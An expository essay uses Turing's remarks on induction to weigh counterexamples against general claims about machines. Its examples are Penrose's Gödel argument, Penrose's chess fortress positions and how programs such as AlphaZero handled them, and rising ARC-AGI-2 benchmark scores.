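Turing had a counterexample to the claim that long observation would reveal any laws governing behavior. He had written a small program, running in Manchester, that followed definite laws and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would do with untried numbers. He had suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time for finding a machine's laws. At two seconds each, an observer could collect about 16 billion replies in that time, which would cover only about two in a million of the possible numbers.

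A researcher who finds no single concept behind a neuron's activations is in a similar position, as the history of the cat-and-car neuron illustrates. By Turing's reasoning, the researcher can't conclude that no rule exists, but the possibility of a rule isn't evidence that there is one.

### Existence proofs

An existence proof shows that something with a given property exists, often by producing an example. Turing mentions the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone who starts at 51 and counts up will fail thirty times before reaching 81, which works because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. The thirty failures don't affect the proof, and anyone can check the answer in a few seconds, however it was found.

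A single network that has learned a concept would just as conclusively refute the claim that no network can learn it. But no single line of arithmetic can confirm that a network has the concept, so the dispute shifts to whether this network has really learned it. Listing other networks that fail doesn't help the sceptic here.

The strength of a counterexample depends on the claim it is meant to refute. Othello-GPT is a strong counterexample to the claim that a network trained only to predict the next move cannot form and use a record of the board. It is a weaker counterexample to the claim that no network can understand Othello, because part of the model seems to follow separate rules for separate squares.

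Several doubtful examples can together make a stronger case against a general claim than any one of them does, but only if the doubts are independent. Suppose each of three networks has a 50% chance of being a genuine example. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them is genuine is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the claim that no network can learn the concept has at most that probability. But a sceptic may have one doubt that applies to all three, for instance that interventions on activations can never establish that a network has a concept. In that case either all three are genuine or none is, and the probability that none is genuine is still 50%.

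### When failures support a general claim

The sceptic's best reply is that if independently built systems all fail in the same way, the failures probably have a common cause, which may affect other systems too.

By Turing's standard, the strength of such evidence depends on how varied the systems are. Three strong Go programs that misjudged rings all used convolutional networks and learned by playing against themselves, which supported a claim about programs with both features. When a transformer trained through self-play also lost to ring attacks, the claim could be extended beyond convolutional networks, but only to other programs trained through self-play, because the sample included no programs trained in any other way.

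KataGo's own hand-written routine counts the liberties of a ring, so the evidence could not show that no machine can. A sceptic who wants to extend a claim from tested machines to all possible machines needs to explain why every machine must share the cause of the failure.

A proof can give a reason to believe a general claim about machines without any sample. For example, the proof that no network can learn *square* from the filled area alone covers networks that nobody has built, and Turing's theorem covers all digital computers. His remarks on induction do not count against proofs, so a sceptic could accept those remarks and still prove a universal claim.

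The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose believed he had such a proof. In his book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that conscious thinking involves something that no computation can reproduce. A review of the book in a mathematical journal, *Shadows of the mind* (1995), traces the argument to a 1961 paper by the philosopher John Lucas. The argument relies on Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent and sufficiently powerful system of rules for proving things leaves some true statement unproved.

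In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) asks readers to suppose that a system F contains every method of mathematical proof that people could ever use. A mathematician who considers this possibility can reason as follows:

1. If I am F, then F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths.
2. The larger system F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F", must then be sound too.
3. So the Gödel statement for F′ is true, although F′ cannot prove it.
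4. I have just seen something that F′ cannot prove, so I am not F.

McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, replies to Penrose that a program can also construct Gödel statements, for its own system or for another. He adds that Penrose reasons about theories in general but never allows a program to do the same. According to Penrose, the philosopher David Chalmers objected that nobody can consistently know that their own reasoning is sound. Penrose answers that the contradiction disappears if the system claims only that particular computations never end.

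The argument is at least the right kind for a universal conclusion, because it would apply to every program. But it assumes that human mathematical reasoning is sound, which is close to the premise that Turing said people had asserted without proof. Penrose explains that he means an idealised mathematician. That makes the assumption easier to accept but leaves open whether the conclusion applies to real mathematicians, who make mistakes.

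### Penrose's chess positions

Penrose also used chess to illustrate what he thought computers lacked. Computers found the following position, with White to move, difficult. Capital letters are White's pieces and lowercase letters are Black's (K is a king, R a rook, B a bishop and P a pawn).

```
8  . . . . . . k r
7  . . . . . b . p
6  . . p . . . p P
5  r p P p . p P .
4  p P . P p P . .
3  P . . . P . . .
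2  . K . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black has two rooks and a bishop, and White has only pawns and a king. But each white pawn stands directly in front of a black one, so no pawn can advance, and Black's pieces cannot get through. White can draw by moving the king around behind the wall of pawns, a defense chess players call a fortress.

White can also take a rook with the pawn on b4, but this loses. Hartston (1996) explains in *Chess / Deep Blue seizure* that once the pawn has left b4, Black can push a pawn there, break through and win. He writes that most computers will take the rook anyway, since being one rook behind looks better than being two behind. Penrose reported that the chess computer Deep Thought took the rook and lost.

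The example has the weakness Turing described if it is used as an argument about all computers, because it generalises from the programs of its time. Programmers responded quickly. In *Computer Judgment*, part of an online discussion, Whittington (1995) said he knew of no program that could solve the position but thought he could write one in about two days. Walter Ravenek replied that his program Arthur already had code for such positions, which checked for an unbroken chain of pawns that the stronger side could not capture. He had switched the code off because it slowed the program down and was rarely useful.

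Another participant gave the position to an ordinary program, Grandmaster Chess, on a home computer. After about 80 minutes, the program moved the king and evaluated the position as almost exactly equal. That was enough to refute the claim that no program could find the draw.

In 2017, the new Penrose Institute published a harder chess position as a challenge. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5.

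Black can move only its bishops, and all three are on dark squares. They can never attack a king on a light square, and White's king can always step diagonally to another light square. White draws by doing this, without capturing a rook or advancing the c6 pawn. Penrose wrote that a computer "just assumes a black win" because of the number of pieces, whereas a human quickly sees that this is wrong (quoted in Futility Closet, *Black and White*, 2020).

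Chess programs misjudged the position. In ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), Frederic Friedel reports that Fritz 13 put Black ahead by the equivalent of almost 32 pawns and Houdini 5 by about 25. Doggers reports in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that Stockfish 8 still had Black ahead by 28 pawns after five minutes.

But a program that misjudges the position may still play it correctly. Friedel expected programs to hold the draw without difficulty, although he had not checked whether older ones would take a rook. He preferred to test programs with a 1992 position in which White can draw only by giving up even more material, because they choose the wrong move there and lose.

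In the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*, H. G. Muller wrote that a tiny, cheap computer could probably solve the 2017 position with the right program. A post in the same thread describes how a program can work out which pieces block which, and so find that only the bishops can ever move. It then only has to solve the much smaller problem of three bishops against a king, which would take about a tenth of a second.

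In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero on 53 fortresses and Penrose positions. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learns chess by playing against itself. They used a quick form of training that produces a weaker player, then let some versions practise by playing games that began from these positions, without giving them the solutions.

| Positions used for extra practice | Tested on | Solved |
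| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All the puzzles | 3.64% |
| All the puzzles | The same puzzles | 96.23% |
| A random part of the puzzles | The other puzzles | 88.24% |
| One Penrose position | The other Penrose position | 11.76% |

The jump from about 4% to 96% shows that this kind of program can learn to handle such positions. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that everything in the puzzles is computable, and that they pose only the usual difficulties of exploring enough moves and generalising to new positions.

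The last two rows are better evidence about whether the program learned what a fortress is. It did well on new puzzles that resembled those it had practised on, but practice on one Penrose position helped little with the other. Hartston had suggested a similar test in 1996. He replaced White's pawn on b4 with a bishop and predicted that anyone who had seen the original position would again refuse to take the rook, whereas machines would not learn from the example. The 11.76% result suggests he had identified a real difficulty. However, a different version of AlphaZero, which combined several playing styles in one network, solved two Penrose positions without practising on any of the puzzles.

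Someone who agrees with Penrose can reply that none of these programs understands fortresses, since Arthur checked for a chain of pawns, Grandmaster Chess searched for 80 minutes, and AlphaZero needed practice. This doubt about the examples is reasonable, but it weakens the original argument. If failing to find the draw is evidence that a program lacks understanding, then finding it must be at least some evidence of understanding. If finding it is almost no evidence, because a program can do so without understanding, then the chess positions cannot separate programs that understand from those that don't.

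### From 3.0% to 92.5%

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that tests whether a system can infer a rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The system must apply the rule to a new grid and produce every cell of the result. In May 2025, the best score was 3.0%. In July 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, verified a score of 92.5%.

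Anyone who concluded from the 3.0% that AI systems cannot solve such puzzles was relying on the argument from machines seen so far, and a counterexample appeared fourteen months later. The counterexample does not affect the narrower claim that the systems of May 2025 could not reliably solve them.

The system must have found rules that give the right answers, because a ten-by-ten grid with ten colours can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, far too many for lucky guesses to explain the 92.5%. But the score doesn't show which rules it found. For example, the correct rule for a puzzle might be to keep the largest shape and delete the others. If the largest shape is also the only one that touches the left edge, both in the examples and in the new grid, a system that keeps whatever touches the left edge will get the puzzle right.

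A system could also solve the puzzle by writing many short programs and keeping one that fits all the examples. The chosen program might compare the sizes of the shapes, but that would not show that the network that wrote it has the concept *largest*, because the network might have produced the comparison as one of thousands of attempts.

A puzzle in which the largest shape is away from the edge would expose the left-edge rule. Researchers would have to intervene on the network's activations to find out whether it represents and uses size.
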